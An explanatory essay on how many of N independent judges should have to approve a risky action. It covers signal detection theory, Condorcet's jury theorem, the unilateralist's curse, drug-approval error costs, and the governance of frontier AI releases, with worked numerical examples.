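# How many of N independent judges should have to agree before a risky action goes ahead

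## The decision, its two errors and the terms needed to describe it

Many risky decisions depend on several people or organisations judging the same proposal separately. Each can be mistaken, and a rule combines their answers into a single decision to proceed or stop. The simplest rules count approvals. How many approvals to require is a problem in the theory of collective decisions. Work on it draws on the mathematics of jury verdicts, which dates from the eighteenth century, and on signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s.

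Suppose a laboratory wants to run an experiment on a dangerous virus. The experiment may lead to a vaccine, but it may also start an outbreak. Seven experts read the proposal without consulting one another, and each answers yes or no. All seven are competent but fallible, so they will sometimes disagree. If five say yes and two say no, should the laboratory proceed?

Under a k-of-N rule, set in advance, the action goes ahead if at least k of the N judges approve it. With seven judges, k = 4 is a simple majority. At k = 1, the one-actor rule, one judge's approval is enough. This is the situation behind the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group ends up acting for everyone. At k = 7, the veto rule, every judge must approve, so any judge can block the action.

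### Two errors and what they cost

The simplest model assumes that the action is either beneficial or harmful and that the vote does not change which. A false go-ahead is a harmful action that goes ahead, and a missed benefit is a beneficial action that the group blocks. Raising k, the number of judges who must agree, makes false go-aheads rarer and missed benefits more common, however accurate the judges are, so no value of k minimizes both errors.

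The right balance between the two errors depends partly on the prior, meaning how likely harm was before anyone voted. Prior odds of harm of 1 to 10 mean one harmful action for every ten good ones, or a probability of 1 in 11. The balance also depends on how much worse one error is than the other, and these two considerations can favor opposite choices. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of inspecting aircraft for cracked wings. Missing a crack can kill a planeload of passengers, while a false alarm only takes an aircraft out of service, which is a reason to raise the alarm on slight evidence. But cracked wings are rare, so inspectors who did this would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

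A single number, the weighted odds of harm, combines the two:

κ = prior odds of harm × (cost of a false go-ahead ÷ cost of a missed benefit)

To see why the product is enough, write F for the chance that a rule lets a harmful action through and M for the chance that it blocks a good one. If π is the prior probability of harm, and C_F and C_M are the costs of a false go-ahead and a missed benefit, the rule's expected loss is π·C_F·F + (1 − π)·C_M·M. Dividing by (1 − π)·C_M, which is the same whatever the rule, leaves

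loss = κF + M

Blocking every proposal unread gives a loss of 1, because F is 0 and M is 1. Approving every proposal unread gives a loss of κ. When κ is above 1, blocking is therefore the better default, and judges are worth consulting only if their approvals can sometimes overturn it.

### How a judge comes to approve

A judge approves a good action with probability p_G and a bad one with probability p_B. For a perfect judge, these approval rates would be 1 and 0. Signal detection theory explains why real judges fall short and why the two rates tend to rise and fall together.

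The theory's basic model summarises everything a judge has learned about the virus experiment as a single score, from alarming to reassuring. This score reflects the truth plus noise. Good actions score higher on average, but incomplete data and lapses of attention push individual scores up or down, so some bad actions score higher than some good ones. The judge approves when the score passes their personal bar for how favourable the evidence must look.

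A judge's answers therefore depend on both the quality of the information and the height of the bar. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Heeger gives the example of two equally trained doctors who examine the same scan for a tumour. They have the same information but may give different answers, because one fears missing an early cancer and the other fears needless surgery. As long as the scores for scans with and without a tumour overlap, no bar can catch every tumour without raising any false alarms.

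Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the information alone. It is the distance between the average score for good actions and the average for bad ones, in units of the noise (the standard deviation of the scores). Nobody can observe the scores, but if they follow bell curves of equal width, the approval rates are enough to recover d′. Take a judge with p_G = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2. Since 80% of good actions clear the bar, the bar must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the average for good actions. Since only 20% of bad actions clear it, the bar must lie 0.84 standard deviations above the average for bad actions. The two averages are then about 1.68 apart. In general,

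d′ = z(p_G) − z(p_B)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

If this judge becomes more lenient or more cautious without learning anything new, d′ stays at 1.68 and both approval rates change:

| Position of the bar (standard deviations above the average score for bad actions) | p_G | p_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lenient) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
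| 1.68 (cautious) | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The cautious bar cuts approvals of bad actions from 20% to about 5%, but it rejects half of the good ones. Doctors who read mammograms face a similar tradeoff. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustration in which a stricter threshold detects 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women, while a more lenient one detects 95 and wrongly flags 50. Only better evidence, from further tests or more skilled readers, can increase detection and reduce false alarms at the same time.

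A judge's percentage of correct answers mixes sensitivity with the position of the bar, so equally sensitive judges can have different scores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, while the second says "old" to 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Judges with the same score can also differ in sensitivity. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, imagines doctors who correctly classify 80% of X-rays with tumours and 80% of those without, and a machine that correctly classifies 98% and 62%. Both average 80%, but the machine's d′ is 2.36 and the doctors' is 1.68. Knowing how much a judge's approval is worth therefore requires both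 rates, because an expert who has approved every good project in the past may be very perceptive or may simply approve everything.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for pooling judgments is the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that decides by majority between a correct and an incorrect answer. If each member is right with the same probability p, p is above one half, and the members' successes and failures are independent, then the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

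In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann compare the members' judgments to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the share that are correct settles close to p, the probability that any one toss is correct. Since p is above one half, the majority is almost sure to be correct.

A different argument shows that accuracy improves steadily as the group grows. Adding two members to a group of odd size can change the result only if the old group was split by a single vote and both newcomers vote against its majority. Such a change sometimes corrects a wrong decision and sometimes overturns a right one. The ratio of corrections to overturned right decisions is p to 1 − p, where p is the probability that each member is right. For members who are right 80% of the time, that is four to one. A majority of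 three such members is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of seven 96.7%.

These figures depend heavily on the judges being independent, and a secret ballot isn't enough to ensure that. Experts who have never spoken to each other may still have relied on the same flawed study. A mistake that several judges make because they share data, methods or assumptions is called a shared error. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that such common causes usually make judgments positively correlated. A weaker form of the theorem requires only that judgments be independent given the true state of affairs. In that case, once we know whether the virus experiment is safe, learning that one expert was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. The figures also depend on the judges being equally accurate, since adding judges who are much less accurate than the existing ones can make the majority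 less reliable.

The theorem also assumes that each member is equally accurate whichever answer is true. In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) find that a large group can reduce both errors only if the share of approvals it requires lies between p_B and p_G, and that range may not include one half. Suppose 1,000 cautious judges each approve 40% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, and half of all proposals are good. Each judge is right 67.5% of the time on average, and applying the theorem to that average would predict that the majority is almost always right. But about 400 judges approve a typical good action and about 50 approve a typical bad one, so a majority rule blocks both and is right only half the time, which is worse than asking one judge. A threshold of 200 approvals would separate good from bad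 almost without error.

Condorcet's theorem doesn't account for the prior probability of each answer or how bad each error is. It considers only how often the group decides correctly, so a false go-ahead counts the same as a missed benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simple majority can be the best rule for equally competent voters when both answers are equally likely beforehand, but it can be far from the best in other conditions. The usual jury theorem also varies the size of the group and keeps the voting rule fixed, whereas a panel of seven has a fixed size and must choose k, the number of judges who have to agree.

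### Seven judges and a possible catastrophe

The virus experiment can now have numbers. They are illustrative, and round enough to check by hand.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of judges, N | 7 |
| Chance that a judge approves a good action, p_G | 0.8 |
| Chance that a judge approves a bad action, p_B | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.68 |
| Prior odds of harm | 1 to 10 |
| Cost of a catastrophe ÷ cost of the benefit forgone | 1,000 |
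| Weighted odds of harm, κ | 1/10 × 1,000 = 100 |

All seven judges have the same rates, and their errors are independent given the truth. Because p_G and 1 − p_B are equal, each judge is right 80% of the time whether the experiment is safe or not, so this panel meets Condorcet's conditions exactly. Its majority is wrong 3.3% of the time in either case. These error rates give a loss of 100 × 0.033 + 0.033, or about 3.4, compared with a loss of 1 for refusing every such experiment unread. The majority vote does worse here, even though the judges are competent and independent, because 3.3% is far too high a chance of letting a catastrophe through.

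Other combinations would give the same κ, and so the same best k. For example, κ is also 100 when the catastrophe is only 100 times as bad as losing the benefit and the odds of harm are even.

The evidence in the votes is weighed against κ. The likelihood ratio measures this evidence as how many times more probable a given vote count is if the action is good than if it is bad. A single expert's approval has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which is weak evidence when the weighted odds of harm are 100. Several approvals together are much stronger evidence.

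A further assumption is that the judges share a goal. Each wants good actions to go ahead and bad ones to stop, and they agree about how much worse a false go-ahead is than a missed benefit. They differ only in what their noisy evidence suggests. Jury models conventionally assume this, as do Marshall and colleagues for groups of animals. The assumption excludes an expert who owns shares in the vaccine company, or one who objects to research on viruses whatever its risks. It also means that disagreement on the panel is a sign of noise rather than of different goals. Even with a shared goal, a judge may vote against their own evidence in the hope of helping the group, reasoning that a vote matters only when it is decisive, meaning that it changes the outcome given how the others vote.

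## Finding out which rule is already in force

Many groups facing a risky decision have never agreed on a voting rule, and some of their members may not know that the others exist. What each member is able to do still determines how many must agree before the action goes ahead. If any member can carry out the action alone, the one-actor rule applies, and if the action needs everyone's cooperation, the veto rule applies.

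Suppose each of the seven experts runs a laboratory that could perform the virus experiment. If six of them vote against it, the seventh can still go ahead unless something compels them to respect the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a similar example. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air, and most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which makes it public. One scientist's decision was enough, so the rule in force was k = 1, although nobody in the group had chosen it.

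### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to show why such groups act too often. An initiative has a true value, V*, which is positive if the initiative would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each of N agents forms an estimate of it,

estimate = V* + error

and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are random and independent, and F(x) stands for the probability that an error is no larger than x.

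Take a harmful initiative, so that V* is negative. An agent correctly holds back if the error is too small to push the estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V*). Nothing happens only if all N agents hold back, and since their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. Therefore

P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For their figures, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If V* = −1, the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the agents' error, and a single agent would wrongly go ahead 15.9% of the time. The formula gives these results for larger groups:

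| Number of agents able to act | Chance that someone undertakes an initiative with V* = −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 7 | 70.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four agents, but it is just under 50% with four and passes it with five. Their geoengineering example has twenty agents, the world's most technologically advanced nations, each of which could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead.

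The chance also depends on how bad the initiative is. Five agents have about an 84% chance of undertaking one with V* = −0.5, but only an 11% chance with V* = −2. For any given harm, adding agents pushes the chance towards certainty. A working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives only one exception, a harm so large that no agent could make a big enough mistake to overlook it.

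Five agents rarely miss out on a good initiative. With V* = 1, they do so only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

Every agent in the model wants what is best for everyone, and overestimates are as common as underestimates, but the most optimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder wins and has often overestimated what the item is worth. With five agents, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and with twenty it is 1.87 above. A larger group therefore does worse here, whereas it does better in Condorcet's jury theorem because majority voting follows the middle of the group, where errors tend to cancel. More generally, under a k-of-N rule the kth-highest estimate decides, and the action goes ahead if that estimate is above zero.

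Harmful action is more likely if agents tend to be optimistic, even when only one of them can act, and less likely if they tend to be pessimistic. According to the 2013 working paper, the curse could usefully offset that pessimism in groups of some sizes. In a large enough group, however, someone will still mistakenly take the harmful action.

### When anyone can block

When an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic estimate determines whether it goes ahead. With five agents and V* = 1, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks the initiative, the same as the chance that at least one of five wrongly undertakes an initiative with V* = −1.

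Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and illustrate it with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays. Treaties that need every signatory's ratification give each country the same power to block. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council also has this power, because any of them can veto a resolution on a matter of substance. The model covers only honest mistakes, so it fits the Security Council imperfectly. Some vetoes may reflect an honest belief that a resolution would do harm, but others reflect national interests.

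### Both errors for the seven judges

Suppose any of the seven judges can go ahead with the virus experiment alone. A bad experiment is then blocked only if all seven reject it. Each rejects it with probability 0.8, so all seven do with probability 0.8^7, or 0.210, and the chance of a false go-ahead is 0.790. For any other threshold, the chance of each type of error is the sum of the probabilities of the vote counts that produce it.

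| Approvals required, k | False go-ahead (a bad action proceeds) | Good action proceeds | Missed benefit (a good action stops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-actor rule) | 0.790 | 0.99999 | 0.000013 |
| 2 | 0.423 | 0.9996 | 0.00037 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.995 | 0.0047 |
| 4 (majority) | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.0047 | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 0.00037 | 0.577 | 0.423 |
| 7 (veto rule) | 0.000013 | 0.210 | 0.790 |

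The two error columns contain the same numbers in reverse order because these judges are equally accurate about good and bad actions. Raising k from 1 to 7 makes a false go-ahead about 60,000 times rarer, but it stops almost four in five good experiments. With the weighted odds of harm at 100, the one-actor rule has an expected loss of about 79, compared with 3.4 for a majority and 1 for refusing every such experiment without review. A group that drifts into the one-actor rule can therefore do much worse than one that never consults its experts.

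Economists have studied the same tradeoff inside organisations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compare polyarchies, in which any of several people can accept a project, with hierarchies, in which a project must win approval at each level. When the people are equally able, polyarchies accept a larger share of bad projects and hierarchies reject a larger share of good ones. Sah and Stiglitz also work out when each earns more, and find the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible. But they measure expected profit, so this conclusion may not carry over to projects where one failure could outweigh a great many successes.

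### The real threshold and the official one

The value of k in practice may differ from the one in an organisation chart or treaty. Two counts help to find the real value: the number of judges who must approve for the action to happen even if everyone else does all they can to stop it, and the number who must refuse to be sure of stopping it. Under a k-of-N rule, these are k and N − k + 1, so they add up to N + 1. Among seven judges under majority rule, any four can start or stop the action. If each of the seven can start it alone, stopping it takes all seven.

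If the fewest approvals that let the action proceed and the fewest refusals that stop it do not add up to N + 1, the judges have unequal power and no single k describes the group. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a geoengineering project with worldwide effects. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. The official rule requires three approvals out of five, but the fifth nation's approval is enough by itself, and stopping the project takes refusals from the fifth nation and two others. One approval and three refusals add up to four rather than six.

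National law can also leave the real threshold lower than it looks. A country may have a careful approval process for geoengineering, but if other countries have their own, a project can go ahead in any country that approves it. The countries are then the judges, and k is 1 because a single approval is enough.

In other cases the real threshold is higher than it looks. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher can pass the molecule on without anyone's permission, and almost certainly should, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. The drug will need many more approvals before it reaches patients. Armstrong thinks international negotiation would similarly restrain a city that wanted to start geoengineering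 by itself. He argues from only a few examples, and he says existing safeguards are likely to be weak against small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated activities and for new technologies. Research that makes flu viruses more dangerous carries a small chance of extreme harm. When critics challenged it, Armstrong writes, the researchers pointed to internal reviews and to reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Such reviews add little independent judgment, even though they increase the number of approvals.

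Counting N takes more than reading a list of members, because N includes everyone who could have acted but chose not to. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might start an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody, and assumed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments. Some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason, so counting only the scientists who spoke up would have given an N of one. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Official lists can also miss people who acquire the ability later. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, until the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it.

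Under the one-actor rule, miscounting the actors can greatly change the estimated risk. If three laboratories with the panel's error rates could run the virus experiment, a bad experiment would go ahead 49% of the time. With seven laboratories the figure is 79%, and with fourteen it is 96%.

In December 2026 the companies developing the most capable AI models were close to a one-actor rule among themselves. Each decides when to train and release its own models. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* reports that the company kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold in August, but that decision bound only OpenAI. Outside assessors have begun to work inside some of these companies, but their role is to investigate and report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and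 will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other assessors, including the research nonprofit Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms Transluce lists include no power to block a release. A government may have that power. According to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a suspension affecting Anthropic's Fable model lasted nineteen days and ended around July 1, after a government agency had approved the model's cybersecurity filters. The companies are also rivals, which breaks the assumption that the judges share a goal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October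 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason unrelated to safety to approve a release, so its approval is weaker evidence that the release is safe.

### Norms for changing the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for well-meaning people who could each act or block alone. Under this principle, each should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole can expect neither too many initiatives nor too few. Sharing data and reasoning may be enough. But the parties may not know of one another, sharing the information is sometimes the act in dispute, and people can disagree even after hearing all the same facts. Fully rational agents could correct for the unilateralist's curse without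 communicating, by each raising their own threshold for acting alone. For everyone else, Bostrom and colleagues suggest norms under which people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group.

Their simplest example is a rule that the tallest person decides. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the decision no longer falls to the most optimistic member. But it still falls to one fallible person, and few groups would accept such a rule.

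A more acceptable norm is to follow existing laws and customs when they would remove the bias. If no suitable institution exists, a group can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. A group can also hold a majority vote among those able to act and abide by the result, which protects it from extreme estimates at either end.

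If the agents cannot communicate, each can imagine a vote and act only if they expect a majority to approve. This works well when agents can predict one another's views, and it helps most when the optimists know they are more optimistic than the others. An agent who assumes that everyone else agrees with them will act just as before, and if all of them assume this, one agent's approval is still enough for the action to go ahead (k = 1).

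Bostrom and colleagues compare the average results of six strategies for five agents as the initiative's true value varies. They find that majority voting does nearly as well as agents who knew the true value would, and that letting the tallest agent decide does almost as well as having every agent raise their threshold for acting. The table below makes some of the same comparisons under their assumptions and adds the veto rule. Its last column averages the payoff over many initiatives whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

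| How five agents decide | Chance of acting if V* = −1 | Chance of acting if V* = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| Any one can block | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.35 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.36 |
| They know the true value | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

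The one-actor rule and the veto rule do equally badly, and both do worse than asking one person. They tie because the prior makes harmful initiatives exactly as likely as beneficial ones and just as large. Bostrom and colleagues use this same bell curve to calculate how far agents should raise their thresholds for acting. Swapping every harm for an equal benefit would turn the one-actor rule into the veto rule and leave the majority rule unchanged. Because the prior favours neither caution nor boldness, the best threshold is in the middle.

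A majority vote is too lenient for the virus experiment, because its weighted odds of harm are 100, compared with 1 in the symmetric case. Someone who believes that unilateral action has mostly done good in the past would want a prior that leans toward benefit, and might accept a threshold below a majority.

### Who should have a vote

Every k-of-N rule also requires a decision about who counts towards N, which Bostrom and colleagues leave open. Counting only those able to act is practical because they are often easy to identify. But if three agents could undertake a project and two favour it, it may seem wrong for the two to prevail when almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. Another possibility is to include everyone competent to judge, whether or not they could act.

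Widening the vote can be difficult when sharing the evidence is dangerous. If a few HIV experts know how to make the virus spread through the air, outsiders would have to learn the method to judge whether to publish it. The 2013 working paper suggests that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the method. This keeps the method secret, but the result still depends on the experts' guesses.

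A group may also have reasons to leave someone out. The four cooperative nations in the geoengineering example might deny the fifth a vote because it would influence their decision without accepting any limit on its own actions. Excluding it could also give other nations a reason to commit to the result. But exclusion would not stop the fifth nation from acting, so the real threshold would stay the same.

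The people most easily overlooked are those who could have developed the ability to act but decided against it because they thought the action harmful. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving them out may skew the vote towards approval. Suppose the seven judges are laboratories deciding whether to build facilities for the virus experiment, which is in fact bad. Each mistakenly judges the experiment worthwhile with probability 0.2, and only those that do so build. The chance that at least one builds is then 79%. If the builders vote on the same evidence that persuaded them to build, they all say yes, so even requiring unanimity among them lets the bad experiment through 79% of the time. A majority vote among all seven would let it through 3.3% of the time. Fresh evidence could change some of the builders' minds, but their vote would still exclude every laboratory that had judged the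 experiment correctly at the start.

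## Estimating the prior and the costs of the two errors

The value κ = 100 for the virus experiment came from two invented numbers, which a real panel would have to estimate. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suggest taking the prior odds from past cases with known outcomes, or from a statistical model of how common harm is. The cost ratio comes from expressing the costs of both errors in the same unit.

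### Which past cases give the prior

The virus experiment can be described as a laboratory experiment, an experiment on a dangerous virus, or perhaps an experiment that could make a virus spread more easily. Each description picks out a different set of past cases, probably with a different rate of harm. The most useful set contains the kind of proposal that the panel will judge. If a safety officer turns away the most dangerous proposals beforehand, the prior should describe those that remain.

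The judges' approval rates should come from the same set of proposals as the prior. Experts who approve 20% of all bad experiments may approve a larger share of the bad ones that a safety officer has passed, because the officer has already rejected the obvious cases. Combining a prior for screened proposals with approval rates for unscreened ones would count some of the safety officer's evidence twice.

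Catastrophes are rare, so even a long record may provide little evidence. If 1 in 100 experiments of some kind caused an outbreak, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no outbreaks in 100 experiments.

The prior also depends on which outcomes count as harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that forecasts of human extinction from superintelligent AI often have a median of about 5%. For a wider class of catastrophes, including permanent loss of human control, the paper uses 15%, partly because 38% to 51% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such outcomes. Moving from 5% to 15% more than triples the prior odds, from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 6. But the wider class may include outcomes less bad than extinction, so its average cost may be lower, and multiplying the 15% by the cost of extinction would then overstate κ.

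### Putting both errors in one unit

The cost of an error is the difference between what happens and what would have happened after the right decision. People often find it hard to put a value on each outcome, but Swets and colleagues point out that they can estimate the ratio directly. A panel might ask how many successful vaccine projects it would give up to prevent one outbreak. An answer of 1,000 gives the κ of 100 used so far. Other estimates change it in proportion:

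| Prior odds of harm | Cost ratio | κ | Loss if everything is blocked | Loss if everything is approved | Loss under a majority of the seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

A majority vote is worse than refusing every experiment at κ = 100, but at κ = 10 its loss is almost two thirds lower than the loss from refusing them all.

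A panel unsure of κ can check whether one threshold is best across a range of values, as Li and Hai recommend. If it needs a single figure, it should average the costs rather than their orders of magnitude. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times as bad as losing the vaccine. The average is 505, which comes almost entirely from the high estimate. With prior odds of 1 to 10, κ is then about 50.

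Drug approval is an example of estimating a cost ratio from data. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, measure both errors by their effect on health. For each disease, they add deaths to severity-weighted years lived with disability and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The harm from rejecting an effective drug is 0.71 per patient for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The harm from approving an ineffective drug with side effects is 0.07, which they estimate from the harm done by medical treatment in general. They assume that a drug is as likely to work as not, so κ is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer.

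American regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best figure is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. A later version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% and 1.2% to 1.5%, respectively. These results assume an even prior. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, κ for pancreatic cancer would be nine times as high, or about 0.9. The 0.07 figure is also an average, and an unusually toxic drug would do more harm.

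Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from an existing standard to how bad each error would have to be to justify it. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 leading causes of death they examine. Regulators who apply that standard are in effect treating a false approval as about 3.5 times as bad as missing an effective drug. A committee could likewise calculate the κ implied by its own voting rule and decide whether it accepts that value.

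### Why one error can cost more than the other

An error is worse if nobody can undo it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, expecting that so few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, since many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. They add that reversible mistakes are harmful too, because the damage may come before anyone notices the mistake, and people who disagree may waste resources undoing one another's work.

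The costs also depend on whose losses count. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, argues that a regulator who approves a harmful drug faces identifiable victims and newspaper stories, while people who die for lack of a good drug go unnoticed. Such a regulator will act as if κ were higher than it is for patients. Private interests can also make κ too low. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from advanced AI could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. For a panel meant to serve the common good, κ should reflect the costs to everyone affected.

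It also matters whether blocking an action loses its benefit or only delays it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes a strong case for a low κ by supposing that the benefit is lost for good. The paper counts only people alive today, who can expect about 40 more years on average. It assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Each person therefore loses 40 years from a false go-ahead and 1,360 from never launching a safe system, a cost ratio of 1 to 34. Launching immediately gives people more years on average than never launching if the chance of disaster is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

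The answer changes greatly if the alternative is a delay. Suppose waiting one year would remove all the danger. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so each person would lose about 34 years of life on average. The loss from launching too early would be nearly 1,400 years each. An immediate launch would then be better only if the risk were below 2.4%. In Bostrom's own model of timing, where safety improves gradually, it is best to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low. At higher risks it is usually best to wait for less than ten years, although the best delay can be longer if the risk is very high and progress is slow.

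Counting future generations raises κ, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay. Bostrom cites earlier work showing that even very long delays can be justified on this view if they make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply to critics concedes that counting only existing people may not be the right view all things considered, but defends it as part of a more complex one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears being killed by AI before 65, calls the case for moving faster abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom's paper sets out to lengthen, so the disagreement is about how likely disaster is as well as whose lives count.

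### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Another argument for a low κ comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the benefits of unilateral action far exceed the costs in most areas. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The post argues that conformity, loyalty and the fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would further hinder progress. Where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, it argues that people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. It concludes that opponents of an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

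Bostrom and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They test their principle of conformity against history and find it unclear whether following it would have done good overall. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

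One of their replies is that successes may be easier to remember, perhaps because they have been larger but rarer than failures. But κ depends on size as well as frequency, so this doesn't settle the matter. If nine in ten unilateral acts did harm but each success was worth twenty failures, κ would be 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, and allowing them all would be better than blocking them all. If nine in ten did good but each failure was 1,000 times as large as a success, κ would be 111. The historical record is also incomplete, because it cannot include an act that killed everyone.

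They also suggest that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, since many outsiders may have wanted the papers published. Their last reply is that the curse may once have done good. Scholars in past centuries were perhaps too deferential to authority, and a push towards acting alone would have offset that bias. Science now rewards originality, so the same push may take people too far. A commenter on the forum post adds that technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse. Another replies that people in every age could have claimed that theirs was different.

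Some of the historical cases are poor tests of the model. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists shared goals among the conditions for the curse, and a commenter on the forum post argues that the cases of Galileo and Ellsberg don't meet this condition. The Church did not share Galileo's aims, and many officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. With the approval rates of the panel of seven, one approval and six refusals are 1,024 times more probable for a bad action than for a good one. So if lone dissenters have often been right, the people who disagreed with them were probably not independent judges with the same goal. Stanislav Petrov, another of the post's examples, was the Soviet officer who dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983. He helped to prevent an action, so his case supports letting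 one person block an action.

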